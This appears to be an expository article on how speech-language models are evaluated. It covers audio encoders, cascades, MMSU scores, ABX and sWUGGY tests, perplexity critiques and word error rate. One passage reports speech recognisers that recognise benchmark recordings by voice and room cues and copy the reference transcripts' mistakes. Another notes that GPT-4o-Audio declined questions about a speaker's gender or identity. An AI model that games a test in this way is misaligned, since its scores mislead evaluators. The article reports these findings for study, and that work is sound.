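# Separating linguistic, semantic and paralinguistic competence in evaluating speech-language models

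## What a speech recording carries and how models take it in

A speech-language model is a language model that takes speech as input and answers in text, speech or both. Testing one is harder than testing a text model, because a recording carries several kinds of information at once. An example is a clip, about a second and a half long, in which somebody says "You finished the report".

In a recording of "You finished the report," researchers call the speech sounds, words and grammar the linguistic content. The semantic meaning is the claim that the person addressed has completed the report. The voice can add to or change that meaning. A rise in pitch at the end makes the claim a question. A sudden jump in pitch may signal surprise, and a slow, flat delivery can make the sentence sarcastic, implying that the speaker thinks the report is far from finished. Stress on "you" contrasts the addressee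 with someone else who might have finished it. The voice also reveals something about the speaker's age and accent, and the echo something about the room. Most benchmarks group everything beyond the words as paralinguistic information.

People can tell a surprising amount about a speaker from a short recording. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*, Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2023) recorded 208 speakers and played the clips to 1,561 listeners. The listeners judged a speaker's sex correctly 95% of the time from a single vowel and 99% of the time from an eight-syllable greeting. Age was harder to judge, with speakers' real ages explaining between 31% and 81% of the variation in listeners' guesses. The results were weakest for single vowels and words. Real height never explained more than 12% of the variation in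 guesses about height.

What listeners learn about a speaker also changes how they interpret the sentence. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, give the example of someone saying they cannot sleep without a teddy bear, which is natural from a little girl but unexpected from a grown man. Similarly, "the report" is probably homework if a ten-year-old is speaking.

The evidence on rooms is more indirect. Teng, Sommer and colleagues (2017), in *Hearing Scenes*, combined three short impact sounds, such as a ball bounce, with the echoes of a kitchen, a hallway and a gym, and recorded listeners' brain activity. The sound sources were easiest to tell apart in the brain signals after 130 milliseconds and the rooms after 386, and the differences between rooms carried over from one source to another. None of the test sounds was speech, so the result only suggests that people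 separate a voice from its room in the same way.

One sound wave carries all this information, and a single acoustic cue often carries more than one kind. *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review of research on vocal emotion, points out that listeners use pitch to recognise both speakers and emotions. Pitch averages around 120 hertz in male voices and 220 hertz in female voices, so a high-pitched "You finished the report" could come from a surprised man or a calm woman. Listeners need other cues to tell which.

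### From sound wave to answer

Most current speech-language models connect an audio encoder, an adapter and a text backbone in sequence. Some add a fourth part that produces speech.

The audio encoder is a neural network that turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works in a model family from Alibaba. Software first measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 150 sets of measurements for the example clip, "You finished the report." The encoder then shortens the sequence sixteenfold, so each vector covers about 160 milliseconds and the clip becomes nine or ten vectors. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses 25 vectors a second, or about 37 for the same clip. Neither encoder separates the words from the voice, so a single vector can hold traces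 of a vowel, the speaker's pitch and the echo.

The adapter makes these vectors fit the language model. A text model represents each written token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of fixed width and can only process input of that width. In the notation of *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), the encoder produces a table $Z$ with $l_s$ rows, one per stretch of sound, and $d_s$ columns. The adapter turns $Z$ into $Z'$, which has the same number of rows but $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the text model's vectors. The paper calls the result a "more text-like representation". The adapter can be small, with only two layers in HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni.

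The text backbone is a large language model already trained on written text. It receives the adapted speech vectors in the same sequence as the vectors for any written instruction, and computes a probability for each possible next token of its answer. Some models replace the continuous vectors with discrete speech tokens, each an entry in a fixed list. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni uses continuous vectors and discrete tokens together.

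Models that also speak often split the work between two networks. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the "Thinker" writes the reply as text, and the "Talker" generates speech tokens from that text and the Thinker's internal representations. Another network then converts the tokens to sound.

### What a transcript leaves out

The older way to build a voice assistant is the cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a text-only language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Because only text passes between the components, emotion, prosody (the pitch, stress, rhythm and loudness of speech) and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) notes. For the example clip the losses look like this:

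| In the recording | In the transcript |
|---|---|
| The four words | Yes, if the recogniser gets them right |
| The claim that the addressee completed a report | Yes |
| Question or statement | Only if the recogniser writes a question mark |
| Stress on "you" | No |
| Surprise or sarcasm | No, though neighbouring sentences may hint at it |
| The speaker's age and accent | No |
| The room | No |

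*Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists delay and accumulated error as two further weaknesses of cascades. Accumulated error matters for evaluation because a transcription error can look like a reasoning failure. In an example from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), a question mentioned a mountie, but the recogniser wrote "Amante". Without this clue to Canada, the text model answered New York instead of Toronto.

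Whether the missing information matters depends on the question, and Billa gives this a definition. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct answer. The acoustic surplus of a task is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the surplus is close to zero, the task is text-sufficient: a perfect reader of the transcript would do as well as a perfect listener. "What did the addressee finish?" is such a question, and Billa also counts factual questions and topic classification here. If the surplus is large, the task is text-insufficient. "Was the speaker being sarcastic?" belongs there, at least when nothing in the surrounding conversation settles the matter.

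The recogniser derives the transcript from the audio, so the surplus cannot be negative. But the surplus measures only what is available to use, and a model may fail to use it, so access to the audio does not guarantee a higher score than a cascade's. On emotion recognition in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, Billa's strongest cascade reached 51.8%, while three speech-language models with openly available weights reached between 30.2% and 43.6%.

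There are also designs in between. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) distinguishes between cascades, systems that reason over text and audio representations together, and "audio-native" systems, in which the speech representations themselves enter the reasoning. An evaluator who knows only that a product accepts speech therefore knows very little about which rows of the table above reach its language model.

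### Why a text backbone may favour the words

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes building a speech-language model from a finished text model as standard practice. This works much better than training on speech alone because the new model keeps the text model's knowledge and reasoning. But the way developers attach speech to the text model encourages the combined model to ignore the voice.

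Qwen Team trained their audio encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text that a speech recogniser had generated. If the data contained a sincere and a sarcastic recording of "You finished the report", both would have the same target text, so this step does not reward the encoder for distinguishing them. The team then held the text model fixed and trained first the adapter and then the encoder to work with it, so the speech components had to adjust to a model trained only on text.

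A later training step also favors the words over the tone of voice. Qwen Team found that their model replied worse to spoken queries than to written ones. To close that gap, they used the model's reply to the written version of a query as the training target for the spoken version. This is harmless for a sincere "You finished the report", but for the sarcastic recording, the target is a reply to text that doesn't convey the sarcasm, quite possibly congratulations.

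How much damage this does has to be measured. The same team also trained specialist audio models and used their output to teach the final one, which may offset some of the damage. Training for transcription also doesn't erase information about the voice. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as happy, whispered and confused. A simple classifier could identify the style from the later encoder layers of all four with 82–85% accuracy, even in Whisper, a recogniser trained only to transcribe and translate speech. Yet the three models that could describe the tone in words named the style correctly only 19.7% to 53.7% of the time, an early sign that models rely more on the words than on the voice. Part of the shortfall is due to vocabulary, since one model called sad speech "sleepy".

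The training objective seems to affect how easily a voice can be read from a model's internal states. Cui and colleagues retrained Whisper to reconstruct the original sound as well as transcribe it. After retraining, simple classifiers that read properties such as speaker identity, pitch and energy from its internal states scored 52.6 on average, up from 28.7.

### Items, accuracy and the trouble with one average

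A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with known answers. In *MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an item consists of an audio clip, a written question and four answer options. For the running example, an item could play the sarcastic recording and ask what the speaker believes, with the options "the report is done", "the report is not done", "somebody else wrote it" and "the speaker wrote it". MMSU has 5,000 items in 47 tasks, and the average clip lasts seven seconds.

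Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly, and it should be compared with chance, the accuracy that guessing would produce. Chance is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and 14.3% with the seven speaking styles of Koduru and colleagues. Their best model's 53.7% is therefore well above chance, though still modest, whereas the same figure on a yes-or-no task would be close to guesswork. A score can also fall below chance, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio got 21.44% on MMSU's questions about perceiving paralinguistic information. Wang and colleagues found that it tended to decline questions about a speaker's gender or identity, possibly because of company policy. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the score does not separate them from failures to detect the information.

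The human reference score, which shows how well people do on the same items, is 89.72% for MMSU. It comes from 15 students who worked on a random sample of 1,000 items. The paper describes this figure once as the average over all the students and once as the best student's result, so it is safer to treat it as approximate. Models can exceed the human score, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did on reasoning about meaning, where it scored 88.00% and the students 82.16%.

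Wang and colleagues tested 22 models, and two pairs of them show what an overall average can hide. In MMSU, "phonology" covers sound patterns, including stress and intonation. The figures are percentages.

| | Overall | Meaning, reasoning | Phonology, perception | Paralinguistic, perception | Paralinguistic, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 60.68 | 79.47 | 53.60 | 31.23 | 46.33 |
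| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.57 | 88.00 | 37.33 | 39.35 | 48.36 |
| MiniCPM-O | 56.53 | 80.71 | 34.05 | 36.48 | 46.71 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 56.38 | 80.83 | 41.56 | 21.44 | 26.25 |
| Students | 89.72 | 82.16 | 94.32 | 92.88 | 89.12 |

Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B differ overall by five or six questions out of 5,000. They are 16 points apart on perceiving sound patterns, and the model that trails there leads on perceiving paralinguistic information. MiniCPM-O and GPT-4o-Audio are just as close overall but about 20 points apart on paralinguistic reasoning. Overall scores would not help someone choose a model to detect a caller's distress.

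These models are old by now, and totals have risen a great deal. In April 2026 Qwen Team reported an MMSU total of 82.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 81.3% for Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro. Higher totals narrow the range of possible paralinguistic scores but still leave it wide, because only 1,345 of the 5,000 items, about 27%, are paralinguistic. A model that answered every other item correctly and guessed on these would still score about 80%. From a total of 82.8% alone, we can conclude only that the model got between 36% and 100% of the paralinguistic items right.

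## Linguistic content: sounds, words and grammar

Linguistic content is the form of what somebody said, as opposed to its meaning. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) limits the term to phonetic, lexical and syntactic information and puts comprehension in a separate category. Phonetic knowledge lets listeners hear that "report" has a *p*, not a *b*, in the middle. Lexical knowledge lets them recognize that "report" is an English word and "repart" is not. Syntactic knowledge lets them recognize that "you finished the report" is a sentence and "you finished report the" is not. None of this requires knowing what a report is. Researchers disagree about whether stress, intonation and lexical tone also belong in this category.

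### Testing with pairs that differ in one detail

*The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) tests models that learn a language from raw audio, without text. Because these models cannot write a transcript or answer a question, the researchers give them recordings that differ in one detail and derive their answers from distances or probabilities the models already compute.

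Their phonetic test is ABX discrimination. A is a recording of "apa", B a recording of "aba", and X a second recording of "apa". The encoder turns each into a sequence of vectors, and software measures the distance between two sequences after stretching them to line up in time. The model is right if X is closer to A than to B. Over all recordings of the two sounds, the error rate is

$$\text{ABX error} = \frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}E}{n_A\,(n_A-1)\,n_B}$$

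Here $W$ is the number of comparisons in which X is closer to B, $E$ is the number of ties, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of recordings of "apa" and "aba". The denominator is the number of possible comparisons, given that A and X must be different recordings of "apa". A tie counts as half an error, so random distances would give an error rate of 50%.

ABX also measures how well an encoder separates speech sounds from speakers' voices. In the harder version, A and B come from one speaker and X from another. On clear recordings, this change raised the error rate from 10.95% to 20.94% for a traditional description of the sound spectrum, but only from 3.41% to 4.18% for the best neural encoder that Nguyen and colleagues tried. The test requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies seldom expose.

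The benchmark tests word knowledge with sWUGGY, in which the model hears a real word and an invented one, such as "brick" and "blick". The model passes if it gives the real word the higher probability. "Blick" fits the sound patterns of English. The researchers also chose the invented words so that the frequency of single sounds and of neighbouring sounds favours the real word only about half the time. A model that has learned only which sounds are common therefore scores close to 50%.

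The grammar test, sBLIMP, applies the same method to sentences, such as "dogs eat meat" against "dogs eats meat". It covers 63 types of contrast, and the researchers again balanced the pairs so that common word sequences do not reveal the answer. In 2020 their best speech model scored 75.5% on sWUGGY but only 56.2% on sBLIMP, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa, a large text model, scored 82.1% on written versions of the same sentence pairs.

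Speech models have since caught up on part of this. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on speech alone and compared it with a text model of the same size trained on audiobook transcripts. The paper added a harder grammar test, AgreementSwap, which checks agreement separately for common and rare words. The figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50% on every test.

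| | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | AgreementSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM2, 60,000 hours of speech | 79.3 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Text model of the same size | 83.8 | 71.5 | 85.4 |
| GSLM2, larger, 6 million hours | 80.7 | 72.9 | not given |
| Align-SLM, built on a text model | 77.9 | 62.3 | not given |

The speech model matches the text model on sBLIMP but scores more than 15 points lower on AgreementSwap, so equal sBLIMP scores do not prove equal grammatical ability.

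The last row is more puzzling. Align-SLM scored highest on both tests among seven models that developers had started from a finished text model and trained on speech and text together. The other six scored between 54.9% and 60.2% on sBLIMP. A text backbone can presumably detect the error in "dogs eats meat". Either this ability does not carry over to speech, or the probability of a string of speech tokens is a poor measure of it.

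### What the probability of audio tokens measures

Text researchers often summarise a language model by its perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. Nguyen and colleagues did not use plain perplexity to compare speech models, because the figure depends on how finely each model cuts up the sound. Comparing two recordings within one model avoids that difficulty but leaves another, which Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, examined. For a recording of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the usual score is the average surprise

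$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. Unlike a written token, a speech token may also carry the speaker's voice, the background noise and the echo. The survey by Cui and colleagues distinguishes tokenisers that aim to capture content from others that aim to preserve whatever is needed to rebuild the sound. With tokens of the second kind especially, a recording can be improbable because of an odd sentence or because of an odd room, and the average does not show which.

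Hsu and colleagues tested this on SALMon, a benchmark of paired recordings. Both recordings in a pair start identically, but in one of them the speaker, the speaker's gender or mood, the background or the room suddenly changes. A good model should assign that recording a lower probability. They found that surprise jumps briefly after the change and then settles, so averaging over the entire recording dilutes the jump. Suppose a recording has 100 tokens and the change adds 3 units of surprise to five of them. The average rises by only 0.15, and a chance difference of 0.2 per token on the other 95 is enough to hide it.

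They propose several replacements. One averages only over the half second after the change, and another slides a short window along the recording and takes the highest value. A third, normalisation, subtracts the surprise the continuation would cause without the opening, so words that are unlikely in any context count less. In another, the model generates its own continuation of the recording, and a separate network checks whether it is closer to the consistent or the inconsistent version.

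The researchers had people rate the models' continuations from 1 to 5 to test which method agrees best with listeners. These ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the global average, 0.73 with the normalised version and 0.81 with the method that judges continuations. The choice of method also affects a model's measured accuracy, with Llama-Mimi's on SALMon rising from 80.92% to 90.42% under normalisation. But not every replacement agreed better with listeners. When Hsu and colleagues ranked seven models separately on each attribute, the half-second measure agreed with listeners less than the global average did (0.400 against 0.444, where 1 is perfect agreement), and combining it with normalisation reduced agreement further, to 0.277.

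One of the models, Spirit-LM-Expressive, has separate tokens for content, pitch and style. The researchers also worked out how much each type contributed to detecting changes of voice and surroundings: 9.6 points for content, 9.5 for pitch and −0.3 for style. So tokens that developers label as content can carry a good deal of information about the voice.

This critique does not refute sWUGGY or sBLIMP, which Hsu and colleagues did not test. They think the global average is very likely still the right choice for meaning. sWUGGY also limits the influence of voice by using the same four synthetic voices for every test item. The critique applies fully to using the perplexity of a natural recording to measure how well a model knows the language.

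### Word error rate

For models that can write, the standard measure of linguistic content is the word error rate. Software aligns the model's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$. If the reference has $N$ words, then

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

If the speaker said "you finished the report on Monday" and the recogniser wrote "yes you finished report on Sunday", the recogniser inserted "yes", deleted "the" and replaced "Monday" with "Sunday". Those three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate of 50%. The rate has no upper limit, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) reports a rate of 141.1% for Google's general-purpose model Gemma-3n on Dagbani, a language of Ghana,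 compared with 56.4% for a recogniser specialised in Dagbani.

Evaluators usually standardise both texts before counting errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognisers. The leaderboard's software removes punctuation, capitalisation and filler words, and makes numbers and spellings consistent. This is fair to recognisers with different transcription conventions, but it also means that a missing question mark does not count as an error.

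Word error rate gives every word the same weight. If the speaker says "you finished the report", the transcripts "you finished a report" and "you never finished the report" both have an error rate of 25%, though only the second reverses the claim. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that software must get exactly right, such as file paths and identifiers. Across 19 systems, the ranking by word error rate correlated only weakly with the ranking by values recovered (−0.28, where −1 would be perfect agreement). Even the system that most often recovered every value in a recording missed at least one in nearly a third of them. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10%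 on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%.

A perfect transcript is also weak evidence that a model can identify speech sounds. "You read the report" is the correct spelling whether the speaker used the vowel of "reed" or that of "red", so an error rate of zero does not show that the model heard the difference, let alone that it could name the vowel. Writing "report" correctly does not show that a model can count the word's syllables or judge whether it rhymes with "retort", either. MMSU's low phonology scores are consistent with this. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents two models for children's speech, one that transcribes words and one that transcribes exact pronunciation. For children aged five to seven, the first got 11% of the words wrong and the second got 32% of the speech sounds wrong. The two rates count different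 units, but children's words are evidently much easier to transcribe correctly than their exact pronunciation.

Transcription is also a weak test of a speech-language model's text backbone. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) compares two versions of the Audex model, with 30 billion and 2 billion parameters, and finds only a modest gap in speech recognition. It attributes this to the audio encoder, which already picks up most of what transcription needs.

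### Recognition results in 2026

In March 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard covered 86 systems. The lowest average word error rate on short English recordings was 5.42%, from a model by Cohere. Several of the systems just behind it use a language model to write the transcript. Later figures are lower, though they come from different test sets. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026), a model from the Chinese company StepFun reached 1.7% in September on an index run by Artificial Analysis. Orze, a combination of three recognisers that vote on each word, averages 3.81% on the leaderboard's newer test sets, some of which have corrected reference transcripts.

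| System | Speech | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 ASR | Artificial Analysis index | 1.7 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Short recordings in five European languages | 2.67 |
| Orze | Seven partly corrected English test sets | 3.81 |
| Cohere Transcribe | Short English recordings | 5.42 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | English recordings over 30 seconds | 7.32 |
| Orze | Call-centre speech, three samples | 6.99 to 9.88 |
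| Orze | 300 utterances from the MInDS-14 dataset | 31.04 |
| DrivenData's word model | Children aged three and four | 31 |

The variation in a single system's error rate across datasets is as informative as the record scores. Orze's error rate is about 1% on clear audiobook recordings and 31% on MInDS-14, whose speakers are Australian, British and American. Speech recognition can fairly be called solved only for the audiobooks.

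Some of the best scores also overstate how accurately a recogniser transcribes speech. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied 11 open recognisers on VoxPopuli, a set of speeches from the European Parliament. About 3% of the words in its reference transcripts are wrong or missing, so a recogniser that transcribes those words correctly is marked wrong. The six recognisers with the lowest error rates reproduced between 18% and 30% of these mistakes, while those with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. In a typical case, the speaker audibly says "thank you, Mr President", but both the reference and the recogniser leave out the thanks.

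The voice and the recording trigger this behaviour. Many of the recognisers reproduced fewer mistakes when a generic synthetic voice read the same words, but not when the researchers cloned the voices of the benchmark's own speakers. For five of them, adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a clip largely removed the behaviour. So these recognisers use the speaker and surroundings to identify the benchmark, and adjust the words to match it. A score meant to measure only linguistic content therefore depends partly on other features of the recording.

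In response, the leaderboard now includes test sets that developers cannot see. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes eleven, covering scripted and spontaneous speech in several English accents. The default average still excludes them, partly because the companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data.

### Homophones, disfluencies and code-switching

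Defining linguistic content as form works well for "you finished the report" but is harder with homophones, because two words share one phonetic form. A recogniser that transcribes the past-tense "you read the report" as "you red the report" gets every sound right but has a word error rate of 25%. Choosing the right spelling requires the grammar of the sentence and, in other cases, the meaning, as when only the topic determines whether somebody bought "the flour" or "the flower". Word error rate therefore depends on semantic knowledge whenever homophones occur. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem in sBLIMP by removing homophones from its vocabulary.

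Some pairs are two spellings of the same word, such as "Mr" and "Mister" or, in older books, "anyone" and "any one". Lebryk and colleagues used such pairs as a further check on their recognisers. Eight of the 11 switched between "anyone" and "any one" to match the reference more often than expected by chance, though the pronunciation gave no indication of which spelling the reference used. A phonetic score would treat the spellings in each pair as identical, so the definition holds, but only if the evaluator specifies whether "form" means sounds or written words.

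Disfluencies make it unclear what counts as a word. Somebody who says "you, uh, you finished the report" has produced six items, but a tidy reference has only four. The leaderboard's software deletes "uh", but a recogniser that faithfully writes the repeated "you" still gets an insertion error if the reference leaves it out. 't Hart (2026), in *Rumble-2-Flash*, treats this as a matter of convention, presenting a recogniser that lets users choose whether it writes fillers and repetitions. Some uses of a transcript depend on the disfluencies. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a collection of German recordings, the error rates of three recognisers rose from healthy speakers to people with mild cognitive impairment and again to people with dementia, partly because of hesitations and fragmentary answers. A transcript that omits these may be easier to read, but it removes evidence a doctor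 could use. It seems most sensible to count the sounds and repetitions as linguistic content, and what they reveal about the speaker as paralinguistic information.

Code-switching, or changing language in mid-conversation, is harder to fit into the scheme, because an evaluator cannot score the words without also deciding which language each belongs to. An example is "you finished the informe", with the Spanish word for "report". De Seyssel and Dhekane class the identity of a language with accent and voice, as a lasting trait that shows which community a speaker belongs to. Here, however, the language changes within four words, and a model has to detect the change to recognise the last one. By the logic of sWUGGY, "informe" is an invented word in English and a real one in Spanish, so a test with a one-language vocabulary would mark the wrong answer as right. Word error rate has a different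 problem. A recogniser that writes "report" keeps the meaning and gets an error of 25%, while one that writes "in for may" keeps roughly the sounds and gets 75%. The leaderboard's multilingual results, which list German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese separately, do not show how a system handles such a mixture.

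## Semantic meaning: what the words convey

Semantic meaning is what the words of an utterance convey, including what a listener can infer from them. For example, a listener can infer from "you finished the report" that the addressee had started it and that it probably needs no more work. Questions that test semantic meaning have the same answer whether the sentence is spoken or written.

Some schemes treat meaning as part of linguistic ability. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) count semantic competence as one of three linguistic competences of text models, alongside vocabulary and grammar, and test it with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues also place semantics under linguistics. For speech, though, it is useful to score words and meaning separately, because a model can get the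 words right and the meaning wrong, or the reverse, and a better recogniser fixes only the errors in the words.

### Right words with the wrong meaning, and the reverse

Billa gives an example of correct transcripts followed by wrong inferences. Ultravox, a speech-language model built on the text model Llama-3.1-8B, sorted spoken news items into four topics, as did a cascade that passed Whisper's transcripts to the same Llama model. When both systems were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct. For example, both systems filed "Cisco & Microsoft Partner for CRM" under business, while the answer key lists it under science and technology. That label is debatable, so some of the errors with correct transcripts may not be failures of understanding.

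The reverse case comes from a telephone service for train timetables in the 1990s. Boros, Eckert and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech*, scored it by concept accuracy, which applies the arithmetic of word error rate to pieces of meaning:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \frac{SU_S + SU_I + SU_D}{SU}$$

$SU$ is the number of semantic units in the reference, such as "destination: Berlin", and the subscripts mark substitutions, insertions and deletions as before. Suppose a caller says "I want to go to Berlin" and the recogniser writes "I wonder go to Berlin". Two errors in six words give a word error rate of 33%, but concept accuracy is 100% because the destination is the only unit and the recogniser got it right. If the caller says "No, to Bonn" and the recogniser writes "No, to Berlin", the one wrong word lowers concept accuracy to 50%.

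Over 10,114 utterances, such differences largely averaged out. When Boros and colleagues varied a setting of the recogniser, concept accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 79.8% and rose almost in step with word accuracy. Word error rate can therefore be a fair proxy for meaning when one system does one narrow task. It is much less dependable across systems, as the weak correlation on VoiceCodeBench showed, and is of little use for judging a single utterance.

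Some tasks tolerate more wrong words than others. Billa decoded the text that Ultravox had formed near its last layer and gave it to a second copy of Llama. Only 34% of the word pieces in this text occurred in the true transcript.

| Task | Chance | Ultravox | Llama reading the garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 25 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 50 | 84.2 | 51.3 |
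| Commonsense question | 20 | 66.9 | 33.1 |

Topic classification is a rather weak test of meaning, even though its answers depend only on the words, because a few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. Sentiment can depend on finer detail, since losing one "not" can reverse it.

### Intents, stories and questions

In intent classification, a model sorts spoken commands into a fixed list of intents, such as changing the language or switching on a light. Fluent Speech Commands, a widely used dataset, has 30,000 recordings and 31 intents, and speech encoders score above 99% on it. To test whether this requires any understanding, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, trained a decision tree on how many times each word appears in a command. These counts discard word order, so "you finished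 the report" and "the report finished you" are the same input. The tree scored 100%, both on the original test set and on a version with new speakers. It learned from labelled examples to connect "newspaper" with an intent, which is arguably a small piece of meaning, but it had no knowledge of what a newspaper is. A high score on this dataset shows that a system can tell the command words apart.

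*Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (2023) introduced a more demanding test, spoken story completion, with two spoken versions of StoryCloze, a set of five-sentence everyday stories. The model receives the first four sentences as speech and passes if it gives the true ending a higher probability than a false one. In Topic StoryCloze, the false ending comes from another story chosen at random, so *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes it as a measure of staying on topic. In Spoken StoryCloze, the false ending was written for the same story, and rejecting it requires some understanding of causes and the order of events. One synthetic voice reads all the stories, so a change of speaker cannot make an ending less probable.

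The two versions should be scored separately. Higuchi and colleagues list both under "semantics", but their main comparison between speech-only and text models uses the topic version. A model could do well on that version by choosing an ending about a dog for a story about a dog.

Spoken question answering is the most varied type. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines three formats. A text model grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 5 and compares answers to factual questions with a reference. For multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the chosen letter. Most questions are synthetic speech, and in the multiple-choice sets the voice also reads out the options.

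A wrong answer to a spoken trivia question may mean that the model understood the question but did not know the fact. Collado-Montañez and colleagues tested 23 text models ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Scores for memorised facts rose about twice as fast with the logarithm of model size as scores for linguistic competence, which in their scheme includes meaning. A speech-language model with a larger text backbone can therefore score higher on spoken trivia without understanding speech any better.

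### Three senses of "semantic"

In the tests above, "semantic" refers to the meaning of sentences. Papers on speech models also use the word in two other senses, so a claim of strong "semantic" performance can refer to any of the three.

One of these broader senses of "semantic" covers everything a transcript can record. Cui and colleagues evaluate the "semantic modeling" of their retrained Whisper by its word error rate, a measure of linguistic content, which fell from 4.43% to 1.96% on audiobook recordings. Wang and colleagues similarly class disfluency detection as a semantic task. Because an "uh" adds nothing to a sentence's literal meaning, their semantics score partly measures form.

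The other sense occurs in the phrase "semantic tokens". Researchers make these tokens by passing recordings through an encoder trained on unlabelled audio, clustering the resulting vectors and using each cluster's number as a token. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) contrasts them with acoustic tokens, which are designed for rebuilding the sound. The name suggests that words with similar meanings receive similar tokens.

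Choi and colleagues tested this on the encoders' vectors, because the distances between vectors determine the clusters. They compared pairs of synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy", with pairs that sound nearly alike, such as "dog" and "dig". In every layer of every encoder they examined, similar-sounding words had more similar vectors than synonyms did. Synonyms were still closer than random pairs, so the vectors reflect meaning a little.

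Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, extended the comparison to four tokenisers and again found much more information about sound than about meaning. One was Mimi, whose first layer of tokens developers commonly call semantic. Using magnetic resonance images of people speaking, they showed that these tokens also track the shape of the vocal tract. They then compared the speech representations of words in two tokenisers with the text representations of the same words. On a scale where 1 means an identical structure, the similarity was 0.329 for Mimi and 0.122 for MiMo. Pairing the words at random lowered these figures by 0.087 and 0.054, so most of the similarity remained even when the words did not match.

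In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) objected that the similarity measure used by Choi and colleagues, which is computed over a whole vector, can miss information that occupies only a few dimensions. Huo and Dunbar instead estimated the part of each vector that its speech sound could predict, subtracted it and trained a classifier on the remainder. In one layer of the encoder HuBERT, this cut the accuracy of identifying speech sounds from 86% to 28%, but the classifier could still identify words well. Even after they removed information about three-sound sequences, accuracy on longer words stayed far above the baselines in the best layers.

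This shows that encoders represent words as units and do not just register neighbouring sounds. But recognising the word "report" is different from knowing what a report is, and Huo and Dunbar say their results leave open how much meaning the encoders hold. Some researchers have changed the label for the tokens derived from these encoders, and *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) calls them phonetic tokens. A model's use of these tokens, whatever they are called, is not evidence that it understands sentences.

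### The transcript test

To test whether a task depends only on the words, an evaluator can give a text model an accurate transcript and the same question that a speech-language model answers from the recording. If the text model does as well, the task behaves as text-sufficient and measures language understanding after recognition.

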